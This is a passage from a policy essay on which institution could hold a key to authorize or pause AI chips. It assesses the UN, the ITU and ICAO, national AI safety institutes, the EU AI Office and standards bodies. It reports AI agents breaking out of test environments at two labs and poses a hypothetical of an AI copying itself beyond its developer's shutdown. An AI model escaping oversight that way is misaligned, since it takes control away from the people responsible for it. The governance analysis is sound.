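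The Assembly can also act quickly. On February 27, 2022, the Council called an emergency session on Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and by March 2 the Assembly had condemned the invasion by 141 votes to five. The war went on, because the Assembly can only make recommendations to states on such matters.

The General Assembly can, however, give binding instructions to the UN's own offices. This internal power is normally modest, but it would be much greater if one of those offices held an authorization key. The Assembly could then stop the chips by telling the office not to sign, without needing any government to comply.

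This is a good reason for countries with few chips to like the idea and countries with many to reject it. According to the Panel's preliminary report, the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has 15%. Together they have two votes out of 193. They would probably refuse to allow the key in their chips, so the route would stall long before any vote on a pause.

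If they did agree, the Assembly would still be too large to examine evidence every week. It would have to choose a standing rule, and slightly more than a third of those voting could block any change to it. If the rule were to sign by default, a government leading in AI could seek those votes from countries that depend on its aid or data centres.

### Through the Secretary-General

The Assembly or the Council could avoid repeated votes by writing the criteria once and letting an office under the Secretary-General apply them. That office could decide within a day. The Charter forbids the Secretary-General and the UN's staff to take instructions from any government, so they are formally independent.

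Delegation works badly when the instructions are vague. In July 1960 the Council sent a UN force to the newly independent Congo and left Secretary-General Dag Hammarskjöld to direct it. Governments soon disagreed about what he was allowed to do. By September the Soviet Union was demanding that he be replaced by three people, representing the Western, Soviet and neutral countries, who could act only by agreement. It failed, but the dispute paralysed the Council for months. A signing office would need a narrower instruction, for example to stop signing if the Panel confirms that an AI system has copied itself to computers its developer cannot shut down.

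Any of the five permanent members can also block a Secretary-General's appointment or reappointment, since the Assembly appoints only someone the Council has recommended. In 1996 the United States vetoed a second term for Boutros Boutros-Ghali, which the Council's other 14 members supported. A first-term Secretary-General deciding whether to stop American or Chinese chips would know that either country could veto a second term. The head of the signing office should therefore make the decision, and the Secretary-General should not be able to overrule or dismiss that person.

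Guterres has strongly supported AI governance. He called for a global mechanism at the Geneva Dialogue, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026), and in September he listed runaway AI among three existential threats. But his term ends on December 31, 2026, and the Council had not agreed on a successor after its November 30 straw poll. The next Secretary-General may care less about AI governance, or may have had to reassure Washington about it to get the job.

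### Where governments stood in autumn 2026

The proposal closest to a key holder came on September 22, when leaders and ministers from 21 countries joined the European Commission in a statement on the most advanced AI. They wanted mandatory testing before release, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). They also asked UN members to consider a new body that would set standards, verify compliance, and convene states when AI capabilities cross agreed thresholds. The signatories included Germany, Canada, Australia and Singapore, but not the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan or India.

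A signing office would need agreed thresholds as its criteria, although under this proposal crossing one would lead only to a meeting. The missing signatures are a bigger problem. If the Panel's figures for large supercomputers are typical, a scheme without the United States could cover at most about a quarter of the world's AI computing power, and one without China as well could cover about a tenth. Neither could come close to the 90% cut that Buterin sets as a minimum.

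The governments with the most computing power seem to prefer negotiating in smaller groups than the UN. In February, the US representative said the United States would "not cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian governments might influence. But it is willing to deal with China directly. The Center on International Cooperation mentions a narrow US-China deal on AI incidents among the developments of late September. Britain plans to seek its own agreement through the G20, a group of large economies.

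China is friendlier to global governance in principle, and is also building its own organization. Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it at a Shanghai conference a year later. Tanner and colleagues report that its headquarters will tentatively be in Shanghai and that Chinese officials describe it as a platform for cooperation on innovation. Inspecting data centres or stopping chips would be a very different role. As a key holder, the organization would depend on Beijing much as Nvidia depends on Washington, so American officials would be right to doubt its independence. Supporting global governance has also demanded little of China so far, since nobody has formally asked it to let a foreign institution switch off Chinese chips.

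The UN's broad membership would make a pause harder for the governments it hurt to dismiss as an American or Chinese plot, if more than a hundred countries had agreed to the criteria beforehand. But broad membership helps mainly in setting the criteria. A small office then has to apply them quickly, and the great powers must already have accepted that they cannot overrule it. An American administration that voted against a panel of scientists will not accept that. A later one might, especially after a worse incident than the one at OpenAI, and the 21 countries could draft the thresholds in the meantime. Until then, the Panel is most useful as a common source of evidence for key holders outside the UN, provided that it gets a regular budget and access to what the companies know.

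## The ITU and ICAO

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) in Geneva and the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) in Montreal are UN specialized agencies that already do technical work similar to what a key holder would do. The ITU keeps the world's register of radio frequencies and satellite orbits. ICAO runs a directory that helps border officers check the digital signatures in foreign passports. Each agency has its own treaty, budget and elected head, and no state has a veto in either.

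### How the ITU is run

Governments founded the ITU in 1865 to connect their telegraph networks, and 194 states now belong to it. Companies, universities and technical organizations can join as "sector members". *ITU Shatters Glass Ceiling* (Alexander, 2026) puts their number at roughly 900, including ICANN. Their engineers draft many of the ITU's standards, but sector members have no vote at the Plenipotentiary Conference, the ITU's supreme body (Internet Society, *Background Paper on ITU Plenipotentiary 2026*, 2026). The member states meet at this conference every four years to set the budget and elect the Secretary-General, four other senior officials, the 48 states on the ITU Council, and the 12 members of the Radio Regulations Board.

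The Radio Regulations Board is the part of the ITU most like a court. Its members come from every region, work part-time and meet a few times a year. The ITU's constitution requires them to serve as custodians of an international public trust, not as representatives of their governments. If they cannot agree unanimously, a decision needs the votes of two-thirds of the members, which is eight. A key holder could copy most of this for the group that decides whether to sign, although that group would have to meet far more often.

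### Who gets a frequency

Two satellites that use the same frequency over the same place can interfere with each other, so good frequencies are scarce. A government must file an operator's plan with the ITU and negotiate with other governments whose systems it might disturb. The ITU checks the filing against the rules and, once the satellite is working, enters it in a master register. Later systems then have to avoid interfering with it.

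An operator loses its filing if its first satellite isn't working within seven years. Since 2019, large constellations have had further deadlines for launching a tenth, half and finally all of their satellites. The ITU enforces such deadlines. In July 2026 it refused to give the satellite company Globalstar more time for a French-licensed fleet, according to SatNews' *ITU Rejects Globalstar Extension Request for French-Licensed HIBLEO Fleet* (2026). In November, Space Intel Report said the ITU had extended a deadline for another company, Open Cosmos, but halved the size of its planned constellation.

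These refusals can cost a company a lot of money, but a satellite that loses its entry in the register can keep transmitting. Its operator only loses priority, so newer satellites no longer have to protect its signal. That is usually enough to keep operators compliant, because interference hurts all of them and they want the register to work. In a compute pause the incentives would be different, since a government could gain by running its own chips while everyone else's were off.

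### Iran's complaint about Starlink

Iran's dispute with Starlink, the satellite internet service of the US company SpaceX, shows what happens when a powerful state ignores the Board. Under the ITU's radio rules, a ground terminal needs a licence from the country where it operates. Iran has not licensed Starlink, but people there use smuggled terminals, especially when the government shuts down the internet. Iran complained to the Board about the United States and Norway, which share responsibility for Starlink's filings.

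The Board agreed with Iran and asked the United States and Norway to take "immediate action to disable Starlink terminals ...", according to de Selding's *International regulators ask US, Norway to 'immediately disable' Starlink service in Iran*. When Iran later reported that the terminals were still working, the ITU noted "with grave concern" that Norway had not replied. The United States told the Board it was exceeding its mandate.

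In January 2025, Space Intel Report wrote that the ITU "confronts the limits to its power". Iran complained again a year later, during protests. Its ambassador claimed that "terrorist groups" were using Starlink terminals to coordinate sabotage, according to ASL19's *Countering Misinformation* (2026). Another submission followed in June 2026, and in October Iran summoned Norway's ambassador over the matter, according to PressTV's *Iran summons Norwegian envoy over US weaponization of Starlink for subversion* (2026).

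SpaceX could probably have complied, since in October 2025 it said it had disabled more than 2,500 terminals near suspected scam centres in Myanmar. But the Board had no way to make it do the same in Iran. The rules let the Board cancel a filing that an operator isn't using, but provide no comparable penalty for serving a country that has refused permission.

The Board showed fairly good independence by applying the rule against the United States on behalf of a government with few friends among the ITU's larger funders. But its ruling would also have helped that government cut protesters off, which people who distrust kill switches can reasonably raise as an objection. If the ITU held an authorization key, it could stop chips by doing nothing, and Washington would have to persuade it to act. Governments that accept the Board now, when it can only make requests, might not accept it with that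 power.

### X.509

The ITU also wrote X.509, the standard format for certificates, which its standards committee published in 1988. A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular person, machine or organization. Websites now use X.509 certificates to prove their identity to browsers, and passport offices use them too.

But the ITU does not run a large signing service. Companies and governments issue the certificates, internet engineers outside the ITU adapted the format for the web, and browser makers decide which issuers to trust and drop those that misuse their signatures. The ITU could therefore specify the weekly message that chips would check, but it has little experience guarding a key that others depend on, so it would need to hire a custodian or spend years developing that ability itself.

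### Dubai, New IP and two elections

In December 2012 the ITU held a conference in Dubai to revise its 1988 telecommunications treaty. Members usually decide by consensus, but Iran forced a vote on a passage in the preamble, and the United States then announced it would not sign. Delegates from 89 countries agreed to the new treaty, according to Converge Digest's *World Conference on Telecommunications Ends without Support from Major Players*. Another 55 eligible countries did not sign at the conference. Russia, China and most Arab and African states signed. The United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and nearly all of Europe refused, mainly because they thought clauses on spam and security, and an attached resolution on the internet, would invite government control.

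The new treaty had 62% of the eligible countries, and the rest kept the old rules. A similar split over compute would be much worse, because the countries that refused in 2012 include the United States, where most AI chips are designed, and the Netherlands, where ASML makes the machines that print them. A majority without those two could found an institution and give it a key, but few chips would accept its signature.

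In 2019 Huawei and its Chinese partners brought the ITU a proposal called New IP, a redesign of the basic rules for carrying data across the internet, which Huawei said new applications needed. Western governments and engineers objected that the existing internet standards bodies were already doing this work, and that the design could make it easier for states to control traffic, including by cutting off a particular address. The proposal did not become an ITU standard. Houlin Zhao, then the ITU's Secretary-General, was Chinese and had publicly defended Huawei against American security accusations. This made his neutrality harder to believe, though it doesn't prove he favoured the proposal.

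The 2022 election to succeed him was between Doreen Bogdan-Martin, an American ITU official, and Rashid Ismailov, a former Russian deputy minister who had also worked for Huawei. Bogdan-Martin won by 139 votes to 25, seven months after Russia invaded Ukraine. In November 2026 she won a second term unopposed, with 164 of 173 votes, according to Telecompaper's *ITU member states return Bogdan-Martin for second term unopposed*.

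The other four posts went to candidates from Bahrain, Japan, France and Estonia. Alexander, a former US official, welcomes the result because he thinks it leaves democracies in control. The Chinese government may notice that all five officials come from the United States or countries with close military ties to it. The United States and China both won seats on the Council and the Radio Regulations Board, but Russia won a seat on neither, and no African holds a top post. This is a better balance among countries than any chipmaker could offer, though the balance was even better when the top officials included someone from China.

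### What the Doha conference decided about AI

The same conference, in Doha, also had to decide what the ITU should do about AI. The existing resolution, ITU's *Artificial intelligence technologies and telecommunications/information and communication technologies* (2022), confines the agency's work to AI related to telecommunications, "within its mandate and core competencies". ITU's *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2026) counts more than 470 AI standards and related publications, finished or in progress, including some on identifying and securing AI agents. The agency also helps staff the UN's scientific panel on AI. But much of its AI work concerns network management, training courses and uses such as farming and health, so it would have to bring in outside experts to judge whether a new model was dangerous.

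The United States wanted to narrow the mandate. It proposed replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in the resolution and prohibiting ITU work that supports AI governance, regulation and ethics, according to CircleID's *Maintaining the ITU “Artificial Intelligence” Resolution*. By contrast, Hill's *Call for AI Red Lines* (2025) had urged an ITU expert group to support binding rules on AI in the telecommunications treaty that split the members in Dubai.

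The priorities set in Doha were uncontroversial. *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* (Gibson, 2026) lists secure and interoperable AI, international standards, and help for developing countries, but does not mention restricting dangerous systems. Of the 179 states that attended, 158 signed the final documents, according to CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards*. The ITU initially let only authorized users read the provisional text. A key holder would need to publish its decisions immediately, because people whose chips had stopped would want to read them.

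### The passport directory

ICAO has 193 member states and sets the standards for passports as well as for civil aviation. An electronic passport contains a chip with the holder's name and photograph, signed by the issuing state. Each state uses a root key to sign certificates for its working keys, and uses the working keys to sign passports. A border officer's reader checks the passport's signature against the working key's certificate, then checks that certificate against the state's root key.

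The reader therefore needs certificates from every country whose citizens might arrive. If 100 countries exchanged certificates in pairs, they would need 4,950 separate arrangements. Since 2007, ICAO's Public Key Directory has offered a single place to deposit and collect certificates.

A state joins the directory by signing a memorandum, paying a fee and giving ICAO its root certificate through a trusted channel, traditionally in person in Montreal. When the state uploads a new certificate, ICAO checks that it follows the standard format and that the state's root key signed it. ICAO doesn't check whether the passport office issued each passport to the right person. ICAO also signs and publishes a master list of the root certificates it has received, which makes it one of the few UN agencies whose digital signature governments' machines rely on.

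About 100 states and other authorities take part in the directory, although more than 140 issue electronic passports. A contractor operates it, and participants fund it through a joining fee and annual charges of tens of thousands of dollars each. This funding arrangement has kept the directory out of disputes over ICAO's general budget. A signing office costing $30 million a year would be much more expensive. If 100 participants split the cost equally, each would pay $300,000 a year, and some would probably leave.

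The directory is the nearest thing the UN has to working infrastructure for authorization keys, but it gives ICAO very little power. States hold the private keys, and only the issuing state can revoke its own certificates. If ICAO deleted a country's entries from the directory, border agencies would still have their copies, and officers could still inspect the passport by eye. States also have to issue a new list of revoked certificates only every 90 days.

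ICAO also cannot make anyone check the signatures on passport chips. In 2018 two US senators complained that American border officers, who had been able to read the chips for more than a decade, still lacked the software to verify the signatures. A compute scheme avoids this problem only if the check is built into the AI chip's circuitry and the owner cannot skip it.

ICAO has more influence when it publishes its judgments. In June 2015 it put a public red flag on Thailand after auditors found serious weaknesses in how the country supervised its airlines. ICAO did not ground any airlines, but Japan and South Korea blocked new flights by Thai carriers. ICAO removed the flag in October 2017. Its 36-state Council has also ruled against a great power, finding in May 2025 that Russia had broken international air law in the 2014 shooting down of Malaysia Airlines flight MH17. Russia, which had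 already lost its seat on the Council, rejected the decision.

### Two break-ins at ICAO

In November 2016 an analyst at the US defence company Lockheed Martin warned ICAO that intruders had taken over two of its servers and were using them to spread malware to visitors. The Canadian broadcaster CBC reported the case in 2019, using internal documents it had obtained. Investigators suspected a hacking group linked to China. The intruders had reached the mail server and administrators' accounts, and could have obtained the passwords of more than 2,000 users. According to the documents, some of ICAO's IT staff had delayed the investigation and tried to hide their own mistakes.

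In January 2025 ICAO confirmed that someone had stolen about 42,000 records from its recruitment database, covering applications from 2016 to 2024. It later said the theft affected 11,929 people. The records included names, dates of birth and employment histories.

Neither intruder is known to have reached the passport directory, and ICAO said the 2025 theft did not affect aviation safety systems. Both cases still count heavily against ICAO as a custodian. The conduct described in 2016 is worse than the break-in, because a key holder has to report a suspected theft at once. The 2025 theft matters because an attacker could learn from a key holder's recruitment files who its card holders were and where they had worked.

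### What each agency would have to change

Both agencies' founding treaties exempt the military. The ITU's constitution leaves members "entire freedom" over their military radio installations, and ICAO's convention covers civil aircraft but not military ones. These exemptions helped persuade governments to join, but Buterin's common signature would allow no such exemption. Neither agency admits Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the advanced AI chips, so either agency would have to arrange inspections of TSMC's factories separately if it held a key.

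The ITU would need a mandate for AI that goes beyond telecommunications, a vault, and a deciding group that meets weekly. Amending its constitution requires the votes of two-thirds of the delegations at a Plenipotentiary Conference, or 120 votes if attendance matches Doha's. The next regular conference, in 2030, might be soon enough, since chips with the checking circuit are unlikely to be common before 2032. But the amendment would bind only the states that accepted it, and the United States opposed any change to the constitution in its *Proposals for the work of the Conference* (2026). The ITU's best contribution for now would be to standardize the weekly message, which its engineers could do without asking members to give it control over anyone's chips.

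Amending ICAO's convention is slower. After a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, members agreed the next year to amend the convention to ban the use of weapons against civil aircraft in flight, and even that amendment took 14 years to come into force. But ICAO set up the passport directory without an amendment, through a memorandum among willing states. Under a similar memorandum, states could pay ICAO to store and publish signatures for a key holder based elsewhere. ICAO should not get the private key until outside auditors have tested its security and its staff have shown that they report break-ins promptly.

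## National AI institutes and the EU AI Office

The ITU and ICAO would have to hire most of the people they needed to judge whether an AI system was dangerous. Several governments already employ such people at AI safety institutes, public bodies set up since late 2023 that test the most advanced models, sometimes before release. In a typical test, a company gives the institute access to a new model, and the staff try to make it help with a biological weapon, break into a network, or carry out long tasks without supervision. The institute reports its findings to the company, which decides what to do about them.

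### Parents, money and access

| Body | Parent and legal basis | Money and staff | Access to models |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology; no statute | About $80 million a year; over 100 technical staff | Voluntary, often before release |
| US centre (CAISI, now CAISSI) | NIST, in the Commerce Department; no statute | $10 million a year | Voluntary agreements |
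| Japan | A public IT agency under the economy ministry; no statute of its own | About 30 staff in 2025, with plans for about 200 | Voluntary |
| Singapore | A centre at Nanyang Technological University, chosen by the government | S$50 million grant in 2022, not all of it for AI | Voluntary |
| South Korea | A research institute under the science ministry; AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026 | Planned for about 30 staff | Voluntary, though the ministry receives risk assessments of the largest models |
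| Canada | Innovation ministry; no statute | C$50 million over five years | Voluntary |
| India | Electronics and IT ministry; no statute | Projects at partner universities | Voluntary |
| China AI Safety and Development Association | A coalition of universities and laboratories with official support; no statute | No known budget of its own | Through members, some of which build models |

The American and British budget figures come from an Associated Press report, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), which puts the American budget at about an eighth of the British one. The signing office described earlier would cost around $30 million a year, three times the US centre's entire budget.

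None of these bodies can make a company hand over a model. That weakens them as key holders, because a company at risk of having its chips stopped could threaten to end an institute's access to its models. If it did, the institute would have to keep making authorization decisions without being able to examine those models for dangers.

### What changed in 2025

The British and American institutes both changed their names in 2025 after their governments' priorities shifted. This is a fair test of their independence in practice, since no law protected either institute's mandate.

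The British change was milder. On February 14, 2025, three days after the Paris AI summit, technology secretary Peter Kyle renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The institute would no longer work on bias or freedom of speech. It gained a team on criminal misuse, run with the Home Office, and closer ties to the defence ministry's science laboratory. Kyle said the work itself would not change, and this was mostly true. The chairman stayed, and the researchers kept studying how people might lose control of AI. Later that year the institute had an interim director from GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency.

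The American institute changed more. President Trump revoked the executive order behind its work on January 20, 2025. The director, Elizabeth Kelly, left about two weeks later, and no institute staff joined the US delegation to Paris. By March, the institute's revised agreements with outside researchers omitted "AI safety" and asked them to reduce "ideological bias". On June 3, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its tasks now included resisting "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology.

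The Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation 134 days after the 2025 inauguration, and Congress did not vote on any of the changes. The centre kept some of the technical work, such as testing whether models can help with cyberattacks and biological weapons. But its duties also include shielding American companies from foreign rules, so it could hardly grant or refuse authorization on behalf of the whole world.

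### The American centre in 2026

The centre was even less stable the next year. The Associated Press reports that one director was hired and fired within days in April. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that the next director, Fall, resigned after three months and that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head. In August, members of Congress began asking why the centre had stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed.

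At the end of September, Trump ordered the government to call AI "Super Intelligence", as Leong (2026) reports in *Trump Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence*. Within a month the centre was using its third name in three years, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Who directs the centre matters more than its name. Two former officials told the Associated Press anonymously that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials could soften findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more money and influence. That may well be true, but being closer to the president would also make the centre a worse key holder.

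The centre still produces useful work through partners. In October the company Scale, working in partnership with the centre, published DualChem, a benchmark for judging the risk of AI models in chemistry, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

Congress may write the centre into law. In June 2026 a House committee advanced a bill to do so and to authorize the centre's funding, as Roll Call reported in *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A statute would make the centre harder to close, but it would protect the director only if it also limited the grounds for dismissal.

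Britain's institute has kept its funding and expertise, but it too is close to ministers. The website that carries *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) describes the institute as a research organisation within the technology department. Henry de Zoete, one of its two directors, advised Rishi Sunak on AI when Sunak was prime minister. In September the government appointed Jade Leung both vice-chair of the institute and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Such links help an adviser get ministers' attention, but if the institute held a key and refused to sign, foreign governments would wonder whether the institute or Downing Street had made the decision.

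### The network

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, governments agreed to link their institutes. The United States chaired the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco that November. The ten founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. They wanted a common science of AI safety. They have since run joint exercises in which several institutes test the same models, first in different languages and then on tasks for AI agents. The exercises show how much a result depends on how a laboratory sets up its test, which a group of key holders would need to know before debating a pause.

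In December 2025 the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. The new name dropped "Safety", and the stated purpose narrowed to methods of measurement, probably to keep the United States in the network. The network has no treaty and cannot bind its members.

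China has never belonged to the network. The founding members also did not include India, Russia, or any country in Latin America or the Middle East. China's own association, launched around the Paris summit in February 2025, brings together leading universities and laboratories and represents them abroad, but it is not clear that the government relies on it to test models at home. If the network held a key, China, which has the second-largest stock of AI computing power, would have no part in deciding how to use it.

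### One key in ten shares

The network could hold a key without any single institute controlling it. Threshold signing splits a private key among n holders, so that any m of them can sign together, while a smaller group learns nothing useful. The chip checks one ordinary signature against one public key. Keys for the hash-based signatures recommended earlier are awkward to split this way, so chips using them might instead store all ten public keys and count the signatures.

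Suppose each of ten institutes accidentally misses a deadline one week in a hundred, independently of the others. A single key holder with that failure rate would be unreliable, but some of these rules would still work well.

| Shares needed to sign | Refusals needed for a pause | Chance of an accidental stoppage in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | 1 | 99.5% |
| 9 of 10 | 2 | 20% |
| 8 of 10 | 3 | 0.6% |
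| 7 of 10 | 4 | 0.01% |

A seven-of-ten threshold therefore looks attractive. Even careless institutes would almost never halt the chips by mistake, and no government could start a pause alone. A flood in one capital or a budget crisis in another would also have little effect.

More institutes would bring more competence, but not in proportion to their number. Britain's researchers can test a new model in depth, but several of the other institutes would have to rely on British or American results. Ten votes might then depend on the findings of two institutes, one of which has stopped publishing.

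Political pressure also undermines the assumption that the institutes would fail independently. Eight of the ten founding members are the United States, its defence-treaty allies, or the European Commission, and most EU member states are in NATO. If Washington persuaded seven of those eight to sign, the chips would keep running whatever Kenya and Singapore did. France would also have influence over two signatures, its own and, in part, the Commission's.

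The minister above each institute effectively controls its share, because the minister can replace the director or cut the budget. Under a 10-of-10 rule, any one of those ministers could halt the world's chips over a tariff or a border dispute. Lowering the threshold removes that veto but makes it easier for governments to override a genuine warning. At 7-of-10, three institutes could find the same danger and refuse to sign, and the other seven could still authorize the compute. Adding more shares would not solve this unless the people holding them were free to disobey their ministers, so it seems better to use the institutes as a source of evidence than as key holders. The key holders could request the institutes' test results each week, publish them, and note any institute that declined to answer.

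### What the EU AI Office can do

Unlike the institutes, the European Union's AI Office is backed by law. The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, regulates general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, which can do many kinds of task. Developers' duties under the Act have applied since August 2025. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations poses "systemic risk", so its developer must also assess and reduce severe dangers, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

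The Office could not enforce these duties until August 2, 2026. 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* ("EU AI regulation enters the stage of substantive enforcement"), sets out the sequence of articles that took effect that day.

1. Under Article 91, the Office can demand documents and other information. A false or incomplete answer can itself lead to a fine.
2. Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model if the documents are insufficient or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk. It can require access to the model, including its source code, and bring in outside experts.
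3. Under Article 93, the Commission can require a developer to comply, reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw it from the EU market. The Office may first hold a "structured dialogue", and the Commission can make a company's promises binding.
4. Under Article 101, the Commission can impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage gives the higher ceiling for any company with a turnover above €500 million. For one with €30 billion it would be €900 million.

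Article 93 of the EU AI Act comes closest to the power of a key holder, since it lets a public authority withdraw an AI model from the EU market. But withdrawal stops sales without shutting down the computers, so a company could comply and keep training the same model in Texas.

The EU AI Office has few staff for this much power. Its model evaluation unit had 36 people in July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), though the whole Office had more than 125 in 2025. An independent scientific panel can send the Office formal alerts about systemic risks.

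### The first months of enforcement

The Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, three weeks after its powers began. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that they went to developers of general-purpose models, with additional questions for those whose models pose systemic risk. Mätzler's firm represents developers in the EU, and he contrasts the requests with the "very cooperative" supervision of the previous year. The Office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser on testing.

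The AI agents that broke out of tests at OpenAI and Anthropic last summer are a harder case. Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped steer the Act through, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI break-in from a company blog post, 高 reports. The Office found the documents that both companies had volunteered insufficient and asked them for information, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which retells a Euronews report. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, disclosed the requests at a summit in Dublin in October. In early December the Commission was still assessing the replies, and formal investigations could open that month, according to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026).

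More than four months after the OpenAI break-in, the Commission had neither opened a formal investigation nor fined anyone over it. Its powers to do so took effect only days after the news broke, and four months is a short time for the Commission, whose competition cases often last years, but that pace would be too slow for a key holder.

It is also unclear whether the Act covers models that escape from a testing environment, a question that Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. A company could therefore argue that a laboratory accident is outside the Office's authority, although this would be harder to argue for a model already on the market. The Commission could reply that the duties on systemic risk cover a model's whole life. Whichever side wins, the Act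 is weakest before a model is sold, which is when a compute pause is meant to stop dangerous training.

### The Commission and the courts

The AI Office is part of the Commission, the EU's executive, and has no legal personality of its own. The Commission holds the powers to order a withdrawal or impose a fine. Its 27 members, one from each country, must not take instructions from any government, and any of them can be outvoted. This gives the Office better formal protection than any national institute has. No prime minister could dismiss the Office's head for refusing to sign, as the American administration could dismiss the director of its centre.

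But the Commission also negotiates trade agreements, and the two jobs can conflict. In September 2025, during a tariff dispute with Washington, the trade commissioner reportedly held up a €2.95 billion competition fine against Google for several days. The Commission then imposed the fine, and Trump threatened to retaliate. A pause would have far higher stakes than one company's fine, and it would last long enough for commissioners with trade problems to ask for exceptions.

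EU legislators can also change the law, though more slowly than a minister can rename an institute. They have postponed many of the Act's rules on high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as 高 notes. They did not delay the powers over general-purpose models. A key created by EU legislation would probably survive opposition from one national government, but perhaps not two years of pressure from industry and a majority of governments.

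Companies can challenge the Commission's decisions in the EU's independent courts, which may cancel, reduce or increase a fine. Cases are sometimes slow. The Commission fined the chipmaker Intel €1.06 billion in 2009 for abusing its market power, and lost its final appeal in 2024.

Interim orders would matter a great deal, because a dispute over a pause could not wait 15 years for a judgment. A challenge does not automatically suspend a Commission decision, but a judge may suspend it if the company faces serious and irreparable harm. Suspending a refusal is usually pointless, because it does not give the applicant what the authority refused. To help the applicant, the judge would have to order the Office to sign, which is at least conceivable because the EU treaties allow "any necessary interim measures". Without further rules, one judge would decide whether the pause continues, so a law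 creating the key should set how quickly judges must hear a case and what they may order in the meantime.

### Could EU law cover chips elsewhere?

The AI Act regulates models and the systems built from them, so the AI Office would need new legislation before it could hold a key for chips. There is a precedent in finance. In 2012 EU legislators gave the European Securities and Markets Authority, an EU agency, the power to ban short selling (betting on falling prices) in an emergency. Britain, then a member, argued that an agency should not have so much discretion. In 2014 the EU's highest court upheld the power because the law set precise conditions and judges could review the agency's decisions. An EU signing agency with narrow, written criteria might pass the same test, but one told only to stop signing if AI becomes too dangerous probably would not.

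Military chips would be a greater obstacle. The EU treaties leave national security to the member states, and the AI Act exempts military AI. France or another member could therefore challenge a law covering military chips as beyond the EU's powers. The EU also has a military staff and a mutual defence clause, so even if the agency were civilian, it might not be the signer without military ties that Buterin wants.

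EU law could empower an EU agency to publish signed authorizations, but it could not require chips outside the EU to depend on them. If the agency published nothing one week, a chip in Texas would stop only because its maker had built in the agency's public key, and the US government could forbid the maker to do that. The existing AI Act applies to foreign companies only when they supply the European market or when customers in the EU use their systems' output, so it gives the EU no authority over an American laboratory's private computers.

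The EU could require the key in every AI chip sold in Europe and hope that manufacturers would use the same design everywhere. Global companies have sometimes applied European rules worldwide to avoid maintaining separate versions. But chipmakers can produce regional versions, as Nvidia did with the H20 for China, and they would have strong reasons to do so here. A scheme limited to European chips would fall far short of Buterin's 90% cut in global compute.

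Europe's strongest source of leverage is ASML's chip-printing machines. The Netherlands licenses their export and could make the key a condition of sale, but Washington and Beijing would both regard that as coercion, and the Dutch government would bear most of the retaliation. A treaty would be safer. The EU can join treaties in its own name, and if the United States and China accepted this one, an EU agency could hold one of the three keys with a clear right to sign for chips everywhere. I would trust such an agency with the decision more than I would trust the present Office, since it could have its own budget and a head whom the trade commissioner could not overrule.

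### The African Union and ASEAN

Neither the African Union nor ASEAN, the association of South-East Asian states, has a comparable regulator. The African Union adopted a continental AI strategy in 2024 but leaves regulation to national governments, and its convention on cybersecurity and data protection took nine years to come into force. ASEAN published a voluntary guide to AI governance in 2024, and its leaders agreed in 2025 to set up an AI safety network. It decides by consensus, and its secretariat cannot fine companies or require them to hand over models. Either organization could help choose a key holder or nominate people to the key holder's board, which would improve the geographic balance of a scheme that now relies heavily on Europe, North America and East Asia.

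## Standards bodies and ICANN

Private non-profits write some of the world's most widely used technical standards. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), both in Geneva, publish standards for most industries and share a committee on information technology. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional society incorporated in New York, wrote the standards behind Wi-Fi and Ethernet. ICANN coordinates internet names and keeps the root key. None of the four is part of a military, so each could in principle be the civilian signer that Buterin wants.

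### How standards bodies decide, and who pays

ISO had 172 members in 2024, each the national standards institute of one country. Some institutes are government agencies, as in China, and others are private, as in the United States. Experts draft a standard in a working group, and the countries taking part in the committee then vote on it. A simple majority settles most questions, according to the ISO/IEC directives, but a finished draft needs two-thirds of the participating countries' votes in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes against. Abstentions don't count. Outside organizations can join as liaisons, which can't vote but can comment and supply experts to help with drafting, and some can propose new standards (ISO/IEC, 2026).

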